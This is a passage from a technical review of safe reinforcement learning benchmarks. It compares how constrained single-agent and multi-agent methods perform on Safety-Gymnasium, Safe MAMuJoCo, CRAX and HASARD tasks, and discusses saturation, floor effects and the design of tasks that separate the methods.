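| PCPO | 11 (89%) | −1.1 (79%) | −0.48 (82%) | −1.3 (81%) | −0.75 (77%) |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 (97%) | −1.4 (83%) | −1.2 (88%) | −2.2 (88%) | −1.9 (89%) |
| CUP | 7.1 (75%) | 0.12 (67%) | −0.01 (47%) | 0.95 (15%) | 0.93 (15%) |
| FOCOPS | 8.1 (96%) | −0.20 (66%) | 0.05 (72%) | 2.2 (34%) | 1.6 (27%) |
| P3O | 7.1 (94%) | 0.23 (78%) | 0.29 (76%) | −0.02 (64%) | 0.36 (52%) |

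On the four Push and Goal tasks, no method completed more than 93 per cent of its episodes without a violation. *GUARD* (2023), a separate benchmark, also found zero violations hard to reach when the limit was set to zero.

The methods fail in different ways. On Point Goal, FOCOPS had a slightly higher safe reward than SB-TRPO, by only about one standard error. SB-TRPO's share of safe episodes was 34 percentage points higher, a difference of almost nine standard errors. CPO was safe more often than either, but it lost points. Wagner and colleagues saw the same patterns in videos of Car Goal. CPO and C-TRPO kept away from the area with the goal and the hazards, whereas CUP and PPO-Lag drove towards the goal and did little to avoid the hazards.

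An idle point robot or car should earn about zero reward and incur no cost on these tasks, so it would beat every method with a negative safe reward on both reward and cost. Of the 44 scores on the Push and Goal tasks, 26 are negative, including eight of the eleven on Point Push. Even FOCOPS, with 2.2 points on Point Goal, earns less than a tenth of what PPO earns there without a constraint. These tasks are far from saturated, but many of the methods earn no more reward than an idle agent would.

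Some of this weakness comes from how the methods were compared. Wagner and colleagues kept the existing methods' default settings, which their developers had used with a cost limit of 25, but tried several values of SB-TRPO's main parameter. They also took the scores from the last 50 training episodes, when the agents were still acting somewhat randomly. A zero limit is also particularly difficult for a Lagrangian method because the average cost can never fall below the limit, so the penalty weight on cost never decreases, even when the method has become too cautious.

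Loosening the limit to 15 helped some existing methods considerably. On Point Goal, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2, while its share of safe episodes fell from 88 to 66 per cent. Given the spread between seeds, SB-TRPO's safe reward of 1.6 and 68 per cent share of safe episodes are no longer clearly better. On Car Circle, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from 0.54 to 11, while its share of safe episodes fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Wagner and colleagues object to nonzero limits partly because the right value differs from task to task. But the zero-limit table partly measures how well each algorithm copes with a limit it was not built for.

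Scores can clearly go higher. A version of SB-TRPO that also learns to predict future reward and cost had a safe reward of 5.0 on Point Goal, three times that of the standard version, although only 51 per cent of its episodes were safe. On Point Button, SB-TRPO kept improving when Wagner and colleagues trained it for more than twice as long.

### World models and safety filters

Some newer approaches come much closer to zero violations. *SafeDreamer* (2023) learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward and cost will follow. The agent can use these predictions to compare actions before trying them. SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using either camera images or ordinary sensor readings. It learns the model from the agent's own experience, so it doesn't need a description of how the robot moves, but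 it does need cost signals and extra computation for planning.

A safety filter usually starts with more information. Like a shield, it replaces unsafe actions, including any that could make a later failure unavoidable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtered agents on Safety-Gymnasium had no violations during training and, at the end, performed at least as well as unfiltered agents.

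Their theory explains why a filter need not reduce reward. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe for ever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in Ω. A perfect filter φ then follows the rule

φ(s, a) = a if action a is safe in state s, and some other, safe action if it is not.

Any policy that acts through this filter is safe if it starts in Ω, and the filter leaves every action of a safe policy unchanged. The highest reward with the filter is therefore the highest reward that any safe policy can earn. Oh and colleagues prove that an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy in the filtered environment has also found a nearly optimal safe policy, even if the algorithm has no information about the filter.

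Building φ is the difficult part. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every episode starts in Ω. Computing Ω for a navigation task requires knowing where the hazards are and how quickly the robot can stop or turn. Common filters get this information by simulating the robot's motion or by computing in advance which states are safe. Others approximate the safe set with a neural network, which makes larger problems manageable but can introduce errors.

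A zero-violation score with such a filter shows that safe behaviour is possible on the task, as a scripted controller with a map would. It does not show that the task is too easy for methods that learn about danger from cost signals. If the filter's designer supplied the hazard positions and a model of the robot, the filter started with much of what those methods have to learn.

Filters can still be compared with each other, but not by average cost, since any adequate filter brings it to zero. Suppose a robot needs 0.2 metres to stop, and two hazards are 0.8 metres apart. A filter that keeps the robot 0.5 metres from every hazard will never let it through the gap, while a less restrictive one may. Both have a cost of zero, so the difference shows only in the reward. To compare filters fairly with other methods, researchers should either give every method the same information or count the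 data and computation that went into the filter.

### Where the suites are saturated

| Tasks | Cost limit | Measure | What the scores indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 25 | Average cost | Saturated, with a few exceptions |
| Hopper velocity | 25 | Reward within the limit | Saturated among the best methods |
| Hopper and Swimmer velocity | 0 | Safe reward and share of safe episodes | Clear differences |
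| Circle | 25 | Average cost | Not saturated |
| Goal, level 1 | 25 | Average cost and reward | Clear differences between some methods, but not among the best on Point Goal |
| Push, level 1 | 25 | Reward | Mostly differences in learning to push |
| Button, levels 1 and 2 | 25 | Reward within the limit | Close to the floor |
| Point and Car Goal and Push, level 2 | 0 | Safe reward | Many methods at or below the level of an idle robot |
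| Point and Car Goal, level 2 | 0 | Share of safe episodes | Clear differences |

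## What published results show for multi-agent suites

Safe MAMuJoCo and the multi-agent velocity tasks in Safety-Gymnasium are easy to confuse because they use nearly the same robots, but Safe MAMuJoCo has obstacles and the velocity tasks have speed limits. Researchers have tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on both. The original Safe MAMuJoCo experiments mostly set the cost limit between 0.2 and 5, while studies of the velocity tasks usually set it at 25.

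### Obstacles in Safe MAMuJoCo

The name of a task shows how it divides the robot. The four-legged Ant has eight joints, so Ant 2×4 has two agents with four joints each, and Ant 4×2 has four agents with two joints each. HalfCheetah has six joints, split among two, three or six agents. ManyAgent Ant is a longer robot made of several ant-like segments.

In ManyAgent Ant, the robot walks along a straight corridor 9 metres wide. In the ordinary Ant task, the corridor is 10 metres wide and its walls bend at 30 degrees. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot's torso is within 1.8 metres of a wall or the robot has fallen over. That leaves a safe lane about 5.4 metres wide for ManyAgent Ant and 6.4 metres for Ant.

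HalfCheetah also runs in a corridor, but its walls carry no cost. Instead, each step has a cost of 1 if the torso is less than 9 metres from a moving obstacle, called a bomb. HalfCheetah can only move forwards and backwards, so it has to keep its distance by changing its speed.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three methods that ignore cost (MAPPO, HAPPO and IPPO), using five seeds for each method. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian started from unsafe policies and reached zero cost on all nine locomotion tasks, while the other three far exceeded the cost limits. No method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task, so the constraint appears to bind. These tasks clearly separate methods that handle cost from methods that ignore it.

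The published results hardly separate the two constrained methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Both end with zero cost, the lowest possible value, so they differ only in reward and early training. MACPO's cost fell steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's was less stable at first, probably because MAPPO-Lagrangian takes only five gradient steps per update, which can be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO. On the Ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO, which has no cost constraint, so MAPPO is a weak unconstrained reference there.

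The difference in reward is hard to attribute to how the methods handle the safety constraint. MACPO builds on the trust-region algorithm HATRPO, and MAPPO-Lagrangian uses the clipped updates of PPO, so one may simply learn to walk faster than the other. An unconstrained HATRPO run would help show how much reward MACPO gives up for safety, but the comparison did not include one.

The experiments also leave a central part of MACPO's theory untested. When all agents change their policies, the theory bounds the new cost of agent i by

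new cost ≤ old cost + predicted effect of agent i's own change + ν × Σ Dₕ.

Here Dₕ measures how far agent h's policy has moved, and the sum runs over the whole team. The factor ν equals 4γA / (1 − γ)², where A is the most that a single action can change agent i's expected future cost. In the theoretical algorithm, each agent leaves room in its budget for the changes its teammates make.

With γ at 0.99, ν is 39,600 times A, so even tiny policy changes would use up the whole budget. The practical version of MACPO drops the ν term and keeps each agent's average policy change below 0.0065. Its zero costs therefore show that small steps were enough on these tasks, but not whether reserving part of the budget for teammates would help.

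### Velocity tasks after one million and ten million interactions

CA-MAMBA, the method in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, learns a world model that predicts each agent's cost. It trains the agents mostly on imagined 14-step sequences and needs far fewer real interactions. It applies one penalty weight on cost to the whole team and adjusts that weight using the cost of real episodes, because the model tends to underestimate cost, by about a third on HalfCheetah.

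The table compares it with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian at a cost limit of 25. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost, over three seeds, except for MACPO on HalfCheetah, which uses two.

| Task | Method | After 1 million interactions | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2×4 | MACPO | 268, 0.2 | 798, 10.5 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 439, 0.1 | 1,580, 1.4 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 1,836, 17.4 | – |
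| Ant 4×2 | MACPO | 374, 0.3 | 1,287, 23.6 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 562, 0.3 | 1,866, 0.1 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 1,574, 0.5 | – |
| HalfCheetah 2×3 | MACPO | 207, 0.0 | 1,374, 22.0 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 791, 0.2 | 1,141, 0.0 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 2,527, 16.6 | – |

After one million interactions, every method is within the cost limit on every task. The two older methods would rank first on cost alone, but the paper attributes their near-zero costs to policies that have not yet learned to move.

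A comparison with an idle robot supports this. If the team version of Ant keeps the single-agent bonus for staying upright, an ant that stood still would earn about 1,000 points per episode without any safety violations. Neither older method reached that score on Ant after one million interactions, and MACPO was still below it on Ant 2×4 after ten million. Their ants were probably falling over or wasting effort.

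CA-MAMBA's lead in reward is large, but with only three seeds, it is less certain than it looks. On Ant 2×4, its reward had a standard deviation of 678, and its lead of about 1,400 points over MAPPO-Lagrangian narrowly misses significance at the 0.05 level in Welch's t-test. The gaps on the other two tasks are significant.

CA-MAMBA's lead also depends on measuring training by interactions rather than time. A million interactions on HalfCheetah took CA-MAMBA about 4.5 hours, compared with 0.7 hours for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 1.1 for MACPO. At that rate, MAPPO-Lagrangian would complete ten million interactions in about 7 hours. Needing fewer interactions also did not make CA-MAMBA's training safer on Ant 2×4, where its average cost rose to 83 after 800,000 interactions and its cumulative cost above the limit over the first million exceeded MACPO's.

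The longer runs change the order of the older methods. MAPPO-Lagrangian earns more reward than MACPO on all three tasks after one million interactions, but MACPO is ahead on HalfCheetah after ten million. By then MACPO also uses more of its cost budget, with costs between 10 and 24, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's never exceed 1.4.

### Tighter limits and fixed prices

The same study repeated the runs with cost limits of 0.2 on Ant 2×4, 1 on Ant 4×2 and 5 on HalfCheetah. After ten million interactions, MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three limits. MACPO met only the HalfCheetah limit, and that was partly luck, because its average cost was exactly 5.00 with a standard deviation of 1.74. CA-MAMBA, with its usual settings, missed all three after one million interactions. When its penalty weight was updated in steps ten times as large, it met the HalfCheetah limit, but its reward fell by a quarter.

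MAPPO-Lagrangian seems to do best, but its behaviour hardly depended on the cost limit. Lowering the limit from 25 to 5 on HalfCheetah changed its reward from 1,141 to 1,138, and lowering it from 25 to 0.2 on Ant 2×4 changed its reward from 1,580 to 1,549. MACPO responded much more clearly, and its cost on the three tasks fell from 10.5, 23.6 and 22.0 to 1.2, 3.4 and 5.0. Testing only at a limit of 25 would hide this difference in constraint handling, because both methods pass there.

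The default settings probably explain MAPPO-Lagrangian's behaviour. Patel and Truong, who used the same software library, list an initial Lagrange multiplier of 0.78 and a step size of 0.00001. If the cost stays 25 below the limit, the simple Lagrangian rule lowers the multiplier by 0.00025 per update, so it takes more than 3,000 updates to reach zero. With steps that small, the method works much like a fixed penalty.

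A fixed penalty weight on cost also did well in the CA-MAMBA experiments. Without a penalty, CA-MAMBA's cost on HalfCheetah was 474 in one set of three runs and 400 in another, so the constraint clearly binds. With the weight fixed at 1, which makes reward and cost count equally in each policy update, all twelve runs had costs below 5. At the limit of 5, the fixed weight gave about as much reward as the adjustable weight, which exceeded the limit with a cost of 18. At the limit of 25, the fixed weight kept cost lower than necessary and gave 10 to 25 per cent less reward.

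HalfCheetah can still expose a bad way of setting the cost penalty. With a cost limit of 25, CA-MAMBA's average cost rose from 17 to 87 when it adjusted the penalty using imagined rather than measured costs, although the runs varied widely. Tests of the older methods could not have revealed this after one million interactions, because their robots moved too slowly for the penalty to matter.

### Warnings between agents

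In Co2PO, each agent uses its own observations to predict whether a cost will occur within the next few steps. If the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, the agent writes a message on a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of the agent's state, a learned signal of its intentions and a signal that it will give way. Every agent then reads up to three messages from teammates whose state summaries are most like its own. The threshold adjusts during training so that agents write at about 5 per cent of steps.

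Patel and Truong report that Co2PO achieved about 7 per cent more feasible return than MAPPO-Lagrangian on the velocity tasks, measured at the best checkpoint within the cost limit. Co2PO averaged 1,709 over four tasks, and MAPPO-Lagrangian averaged 1,593. With three seeds per method, none of the four differences is significant on its own in Welch's t-test. However, Co2PO scored higher on all four tasks by similar amounts, between 6.5 and 7.9 per cent, so the gain is probably real.

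The methods rank in the opposite order on safety during training. Between 29 and 45 per cent of Co2PO's evaluation episodes exceeded the limit, depending on the task, whereas none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's did. Part of this difference may come from the settings, because Co2PO started with a penalty weight of 0.1 instead of 0.78 and its policies had a learning rate more than five times as high.

The settings alone do not seem to explain the gain in reward. Patel and Truong removed Co2PO's blackboard on two tasks and left the rest of the training unchanged. The best safe reward fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on HalfCheetah 2×3 and from 1,468 to 1,365 on Ant 4×2. MAPPO-Lagrangian earned about the same as this reduced version, with 1,904 and 1,374.

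### MultiGoal

Patel and Truong also tested MultiGoal, a family of Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which separate ant robots navigate a shared space. Their account of the results is inconsistent. They write that no method met the cost budget in any MultiGoal setting, but a summary table lists a feasible return for every method, which requires at least one checkpoint within the budget.

The results for each level of MultiGoal explain the mismatch. At level 0, every method had zero cost throughout, including MAPPO and HAPPO, which ignore cost. At levels 1 and 2, every method exceeded the cost limit of 25 in every evaluation episode. The feasible returns in the summary therefore all come from level 0.

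Level 0 therefore provides no evidence about safety, only about how well each method learned to reach goals. Co2PO's best reward there was 10, compared with about 7 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 13 for HAPPO. The paper describes the gain over MAPPO-Lagrangian as an improvement of roughly 40 per cent in a setting that demands coordination.

The other two levels have a floor effect on safety, with final average costs ranging from 47 to 79 at level 1 and from 59 to 87 at level 2. At level 1, HAPPO had the highest reward (8.8) and the lowest average cost, although the cost difference is within the noise. The constrained methods earned a reward of less than 3 at that level and were no safer.

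All of these runs lasted three million steps, so longer training might bring some methods under the limit. Measuring the cost for a team of ants that stands still would be a useful check. If that cost also exceeded 25, the problem would be the starting positions or the limit. If it did not, the constrained methods would have failed to find even that simple solution.

### Perturbed observations

Methods that tie under normal conditions might still differ when their sensors are unreliable. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested four trained methods on a task in which six agents control a simulated robot hand turning an object. The strongest test made small changes to three agents' observations, chosen to raise the predicted cost even after the other agents reacted.

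MAPPO-Lagrangian and WCMASAC, a method based on SAC, had the most similar normal scores. MAPPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 619 and a cost of 0, while WCMASAC had a reward of 633 and a cost of 7. Under this attack, both methods kept their reward, and their costs rose by almost the same amount, to 21 and 26. Random noise of the same size did not separate them either, since MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed at 0 and WCMASAC's rose only to 8.

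Under the perturbations, MACPO's cost rose from 66 to 130, and that of HASAC-Lag, another SAC-based method, rose from 27 to 47. Their normal rewards were close, at 526 and 543, but MACPO's higher normal cost showed that it was less safe. The perturbations therefore mostly enlarged a difference that was already visible on this task. One closely matched pair is weak evidence about other methods or the velocity tasks.

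### Whether limbs of one body test coordination

Agents that control different legs of one robot have to coordinate to walk, but it is less clear that they have to coordinate to be safe. In both benchmarks, the cost depends on the position or speed of the whole body, so no agent can guarantee alone that the constraint is met. On a velocity task, though, every agent's safe response is to slow down, so the agents don't have to agree on who goes first. The bent corridors of Safe MAMuJoCo probably demand more coordination, because the legs have to turn the body together.

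In Patel and Truong's results, dividing the same body among more agents did not consistently make the limit harder to meet. It should have done so if coordination were the main obstacle to safety. When HalfCheetah went from two agents to six, Co2PO's final cost fell from 15 to 9 and MAPPO-Lagrangian's rose from 1 to 2, while both methods earned 7 to 9 per cent less reward. MACPO's cost rose from 0.5 to 25.3, but its reward also rose from 657 to 1,159, so the cost probably rose just because its robot had learned to run. On Ant, going from two agents to four barely changed the cost of any of the three methods.

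Results for a single controller also suggest that dividing control among agents mainly affects locomotion. In OmniSafe, PPO-Lag controlled the whole ant and earned 3,262 points within the limit. The highest team reward on Ant in the CA-MAMBA study was 2,268, with a safety cost of 24. The team's speed limit was slightly lower, but that explains only about 100 points of the gap. Training also differed between the two studies, so the rest of the gap is only a rough indication of the effect of dividing control.

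CA-MAMBA's no-communication test gives more direct evidence. Its agents normally exchange messages about their previous actions and what they have inferred about the robot's state, but in this test they acted without them in every real episode. At the cost limit of 25, reward on Ant 4×2 rose from 1,574 to 1,657, and reward on Ant 2×4 fell from 1,836 to 1,491, which is within the variation between runs. Costs on both tasks hardly changed.

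On HalfCheetah, however, reward fell from 2,527 to 982 without messages, and average cost rose from 17 to 64. Reward was lower from 500,000 interactions onwards, but cost was not consistently higher. At 900,000 interactions, cost was about 3 without messages and 4 with them, and the final spread across the three runs suggests that one run caused most of the increase. Messages therefore seem to improve reward on HalfCheetah but have no clear effect on safety.

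Removing messages sometimes affected results on Ant. At the limit of 0.2, it cut reward on Ant 2×4 from 2,268 to 1,192 and cost from 24 to 0.9. The agents without messages came closer to the limit, probably because they moved more slowly. However, they had still used messages in their imagined training, so some of the lost reward may come from suddenly lacking information they had learned to rely on. Agents trained without messages might do better.

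The strongest evidence that these tasks involve coordination is that Co2PO lost its advantage without the blackboard. Its reward fell, but its final costs stayed below the limit on both velocity tasks. Each agent observes only part of the robot, so the blackboard's messages may have helped mainly by describing the other limbs.

Safety did worsen when Patel and Truong stopped training the agents to predict hazards. On Ant 4×2, the final cost rose from 11 to 28 and the best safe reward fell from 1,468 to 566. This suggests that useful warnings may help a team stay within the limit. But the standard deviation of the final cost was 22. The version with no blackboard also stayed safe, so poorly timed messages may have been worse than no messages.

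The velocity tasks also assign every agent the same cost, so they cannot test whether a method stops one agent from keeping its own cost low at a teammate's expense.

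## Designing tasks that separate ways of handling constraints

A speed limit tests little, because an agent can comply by slowing down. To expose differences between safety methods, a designer can choose task properties that test particular parts of them. For example, a sharp conflict between reward and safety tests how a method weighs cost against reward, and a long delay between an action and its harm tests how well the method predicts future cost. CRAX provides the broadest evidence, because Tomilin and colleagues ran eight methods with ten seeds each on eight tasks at three difficulty levels.

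### The three levels of CRAX

From one level to the next, CRAX changes mainly one feature of each task. The table shows four of the eight.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 12 hazard zones | 8 hazard zones, 8 solid obstacles | 12 hazard zones, 8 solid obstacles |
| Point Push | Goal stands still | Goal moves at speed 0.3 | Goal moves at speed 0.6 |
| Spider Lift | 2 of 6 feet must stay off the ground | 3 feet | 4 feet |
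| Point Circle | Boundary on one axis, no hazards | Tighter boundary on both axes, 1 hazard | Tighter still, 2 hazards |

In Goal, the goals also shrink at higher levels. In Push, the robot has to anticipate where the moving goal will be when the block arrives. In Circle, the robot gets the most reward by orbiting outside the boundary, so a tighter boundary forces it further from that path.

The next table shows each method's wins and the share of tasks on which it was safe. A method wins a task if it earns the highest reward of any safe method. CRPO takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step to reduce cost otherwise.

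| Method | Level 1: wins, safe | Level 2: wins, safe | Level 3: wins, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 1, 25% | 1, 12% | 0, 0% |
| Fixed penalty | 0, 88% | 0, 38% | 1, 25% |
| PPO-Lag | 2, 88% | 0, 100% | 0, 100% |
| PPO-PID | 0, 100% | 0, 50% | 1, 88% |
| Sauté | 1, 38% | 0, 25% | 0, 12% |
| P3O | 2, 62% | 3, 75% | 3, 75% |
| FOCOPS | 1, 75% | 2, 88% | 3, 88% |
| CRPO | 1, 75% | 2, 62% | 0, 38% |

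The safe percentages do not show how far a method exceeded the cost limit. PPO-PID fell to 50 per cent at Level 2 because it exceeded the limit of 25 on four tasks, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. The fixed penalty exceeded the limit on five tasks, with costs between 34 and 333.

### Conflict between reward and safety

Unconstrained PPO was safe on two of CRAX's eight tasks at Level 1, Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height. At Level 2 it was safe only on Walker Pathway, where it also earned more reward than any safety method, and at Level 3 it was safe on none. Raising the level created a conflict between reward and safety that the easier versions of these two tasks lacked.

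Other robot tasks vary in the same way. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its method with unconstrained SAC and found that the optimal policy was safe on some tasks but not on others. SAC could not learn the paper's air hockey task, so the comparison has no unconstrained baseline for that task.

A fixed penalty should fail as the conflict gets sharper, because a weight that works at one level may be far too small at the next. Its safe percentages fall from level to level, which confirms this.

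A Lagrangian method should instead stay within the limit but lose reward because it stays cautious for too long. PPO-Lag stayed within the limit, but at Level 3 it earned only 7 points on Goal, where P3O earned 56, and 6 on Push, where FOCOPS earned 41. Caution explains only part of this. On Goal at Level 2, PPO-Lag had a cost of 7 and left most of its budget unused. On Push at Level 3, it used 24.9 of its 25 units and still earned very little, which suggests that it had not learned to push well. Its untuned PPO settings, which greatly reduced its reward on the easiest level of Push, may also explain this.

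### Tightness of the limit

A designer can make a task harder by lowering the cost limit, without changing the environment, as Tomilin and colleagues did in their CRAX sweep with PPO-Lag.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) ran a similar sweep in *HASARD* on six tasks built with the engine of the video game Doom, in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. PPO-Lag again followed the limits.

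Another experiment varied the weight of a fixed penalty. In Detonator's Dilemma, the agent earns points by shooting explosive barrels and incurs a cost for harming bystanders or itself. Adaptive methods such as PPO-PID settled at a cost of about 5. With a fixed weight of 1, the cost was 6.4 and the reward 18. With a weight of 2, the cost fell to 0.2 and the reward to 0.6, because the agent had almost stopped shooting. In Precipice Plunge, where the agent climbs down a cave and falls cause damage, weights of 1 and 2 both earned about 200 points at a cost below 3. Under a tight cost limit, the first task therefore reveals the weakness of fixed penalties, but the second does not, because descending carefully gives up little reward.

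### Random layouts and disturbances

Shuffling the hazards in every episode should defeat open-loop controllers, agents that have memorised a route, and shields that rely on an outdated map. It should do less to separate methods that all read the same sensors. CRAX places the hazards on Pathway at random, with varying gaps and sideways offsets, so the robot has to time its steps. Tomilin and colleagues did not also train agents on a fixed layout, which would take few resources, so their results cannot show how much the shuffling contributes.

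Randomness can also affect the robot itself. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides balancing and flying tasks in which the experimenter can add noise to the controls or sensors, push the robot, or change its mass and dimensions. Without such disturbances, three safety methods ended up obeying the constraints about equally well on a task where a cart balances a pole. One planned ahead using a physical model with a learned correction, one used a model to filter out unsafe actions, and one added a learned safety layer to PPO. The first two needed much less data because they started with an approximate model.

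How well controllers balanced the pole depended on the type of disturbance. An agent trained against an adversary that disturbed its controls coped well with control noise but less well with a pole of the wrong length. Controllers with a physical model were less sensitive to the pole's length but no better at handling control noise. A benchmark with only one kind of disturbance would therefore favour one family of controllers. These tests measured balancing, so they don't show whether the same disturbances separate methods by constraint violations.

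### Delay between action and harm

A delay between an action and the harm it causes should hurt methods that judge actions by their immediate cost, such as a shield that looks one step ahead, and methods that learn to predict discounted future cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a harm 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its full value, and a harm 300 steps away for only 5 per cent. A Lagrangian method may increase its penalty in response to the high total cost, but this also makes the agent more cautious about immediate dangers.

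Existing experiments do not isolate this effect. In HASARD's Collateral Damage, the agent fires slow rockets at distant moving targets and must predict where bystanders will be when a rocket lands. From Level 1 to Level 3, PPO-PID's reward fell from 43 to 15 and PPO-Lag's from 29 to 12. The gap between them narrowed, but the higher levels also have fewer and faster targets and more bystanders. A human player earned 16 points at Level 3, barely more than PPO-PID, so current methods seem able to handle a delay of this length. Changing only the rocket's speed would be a cleaner test.

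*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) has longer delays. It is a suite of nine industrial planning problems with hard operational constraints such as storage limits and equipment availability. In two tasks about scheduling a chemical plant, starting a batch uses up materials at once but delivers the product several periods later. All eight safety methods finished with costs between 71 and 84, against a limit of 25. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this partly to delayed feedback and partly to the fact that a small change of action can abruptly make a schedule infeasible. Delay may have contributed to this floor effect, but we cannot tell from the scores which method handles delay better.

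### Irreversible harm

When a single violation can destroy the robot, methods that limit average cost will probably allow occasional disasters if the limit is loose and make the robot too cautious if the limit is zero.

HASARD has a version with hard constraints, in which a violation ends the episode or erases the agent's progress. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, a fixed-penalty version and PPO-Lag on it. On five of the six tasks, PPO-Lag earned almost no reward, mostly because it chose to do nothing. On the sixth, Precipice Plunge, it learned to climb down safely and earned 194 points, while the other two methods leapt, died and earned fewer than 40. That task has a safe staircase where the agent can collect reward from the first careful step, which probably explains why caution did not stop PPO-Lag from learning.

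Ending the episode after a disaster can let an agent learn safety from the reward alone, which weakens the test. In Armament Burden, an agent that carries too much loses all the weapons it has collected, and with them the reward for delivering them. PPO learned to avoid heavy weapons even though its training did not use the cost. Designers can avoid this problem by having the simulator record the disaster as a cost and let the episode continue.

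Methods built to prevent irreversible harm also need to be tested on tasks where harm is irreversible. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* treats safety as survival and judges cost at each step. Safety-Gymnasium instead sets a cost budget for the whole episode, so the paper had to convert each limit d into a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ), which would be 0.25 for a limit of 25 and a γ of 0.99. Its two methods greatly reduced violations compared with an unconstrained agent, but a budget task cannot show whether they are better at preventing harm that must never happen.

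### Several constraints at once

A method that penalizes the sum of all violations with a single weight can reduce one violation by increasing another. CRAX and HASARD use a single limit per task, so neither can be used to detect this trade-off.

SafeOR-Gym records different violations separately but gives the methods only their sum. In its blending task, an agent mixes raw materials into products while respecting storage limits, quality limits and a rule against filling and emptying a tank at the same time. CPO, the Lagrangian version of TRPO and CRPO quickly eliminated storage violations, but their violations of the tank rule rose sharply. Each method's total violation ended between 190 and 200, and each earned almost no reward. In a task about producing liquid gases, agents first learned not to overfill the tanks. The methods that had reduced overfilling most then began to miss deliveries.

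These results confirm that violations can move from one constraint to another. No method in the comparison used a separate penalty weight for each constraint, so the results don't show whether that would help.

### Limited observation

Limiting what an agent can observe makes it harder to predict which actions will incur costs. This should hurt methods that rely on learned cost predictions and shields that need exact positions. It can also prevent any agent from learning the task.

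CRAX's camera tests mostly produced the second outcome. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, PPO-Lag, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel images, taken either from the robot or from outside it. Five of the eight tasks showed a floor effect. Even PPO, which ignores cost, did poorly on them, so the difficulty there lies in seeing and moving rather than in safety.

On Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less reward with the robot's camera than with ordinary sensors, and even less with the outside camera. The limit also became harder to meet. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block.

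Vision does not have to produce a floor. HASARD also uses images, but its agents choose from a small set of actions and receive frequent rewards. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones. At higher levels the lights go out periodically and there are more harmful items. PPO earned 51 points at Level 1 and 53 at Level 3, so the task remained learnable. The safety methods reacted very differently:

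| Method | Level 1: reward, cost | Level 3: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 28, 6.8 | 0, 0 |
| PPO-Lag | 36, 5.3 | 8, 9.7 |
| PPO-PID | 38, 4.9 | 14, 5.1 |
| P3O | 38, 4.8 | 14, 4.2 |

The fixed-penalty agent stopped collecting anything, PPO-Lag earned less reward and failed to control its cost, and the other two kept their costs down but earned much less. Darkness and extra hazards appeared together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. At Level 3, a human player earned 37 points with a cost of 4.2. The room contains night-vision goggles at these levels, but none of the trained agents learned to look for them consistently.

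Giving agents better images tests more directly whether poor vision limits their reward. On the middle level of Precipice Plunge, adding depth information for every pixel raised PPO's reward by 34 per cent. On the middle level of Armament Burden, colouring each type of object uniformly raised PPO-PID's reward by 21 per cent at a similar cost. Poor vision therefore reduced reward, but neither test compared several safety methods.

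### Why harder tasks do not always separate methods better

One could object that all these properties simply make tasks harder, and that a hard enough task will eventually expose every weakness. But methods also become indistinguishable when all of them fail. Suppose a method with skill s completes a task of difficulty x safely with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(x − s)).

If two methods have skills of 0 and 1, their success rates differ by about 1 percentage point at a difficulty of −4, 24 points at 0.5 and 1 point at 5. The difference is largest at intermediate difficulties, where both success rates are well away from 0% and 100%.

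CRAX's Spider Lift follows this pattern. PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and P3O were all safe at every level, with these rewards:

| Method | Two feet raised | Three feet raised | Four feet raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 15.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| PPO-PID | 15.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| P3O | 16.6 | 13.6 | 0.1 |

Only the middle level separates the methods well. P3O officially ranked first on the hardest level with 0.1 points. Unconstrained PPO earned 15.6 there, so the robot can walk, but nobody has shown that it can walk on two legs. A scripted gait would reveal whether the task is possible.

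On Humanoid Velocity, a tighter speed limit narrowed the differences between the methods' scores without making any of them fail. At Level 1, the fixed penalty, PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and P3O scored between 1,626 and 2,443 points. At Level 3, fewer than 60 points separated them, probably because all four were close to the highest score possible at the lower speed.

On Goal, by contrast, rewards differed more between methods at Level 2 than at Level 1. At Level 1, PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and CRPO earned between 33 and 34 points within the limit, and unconstrained PPO earned only 37. At Level 2, safe rewards ranged from 17 for PPO-Lag to 73 for FOCOPS. Some of that spread has little to do with safety, since Sauté earned twice as much as PPO although the limit had no practical effect on either.

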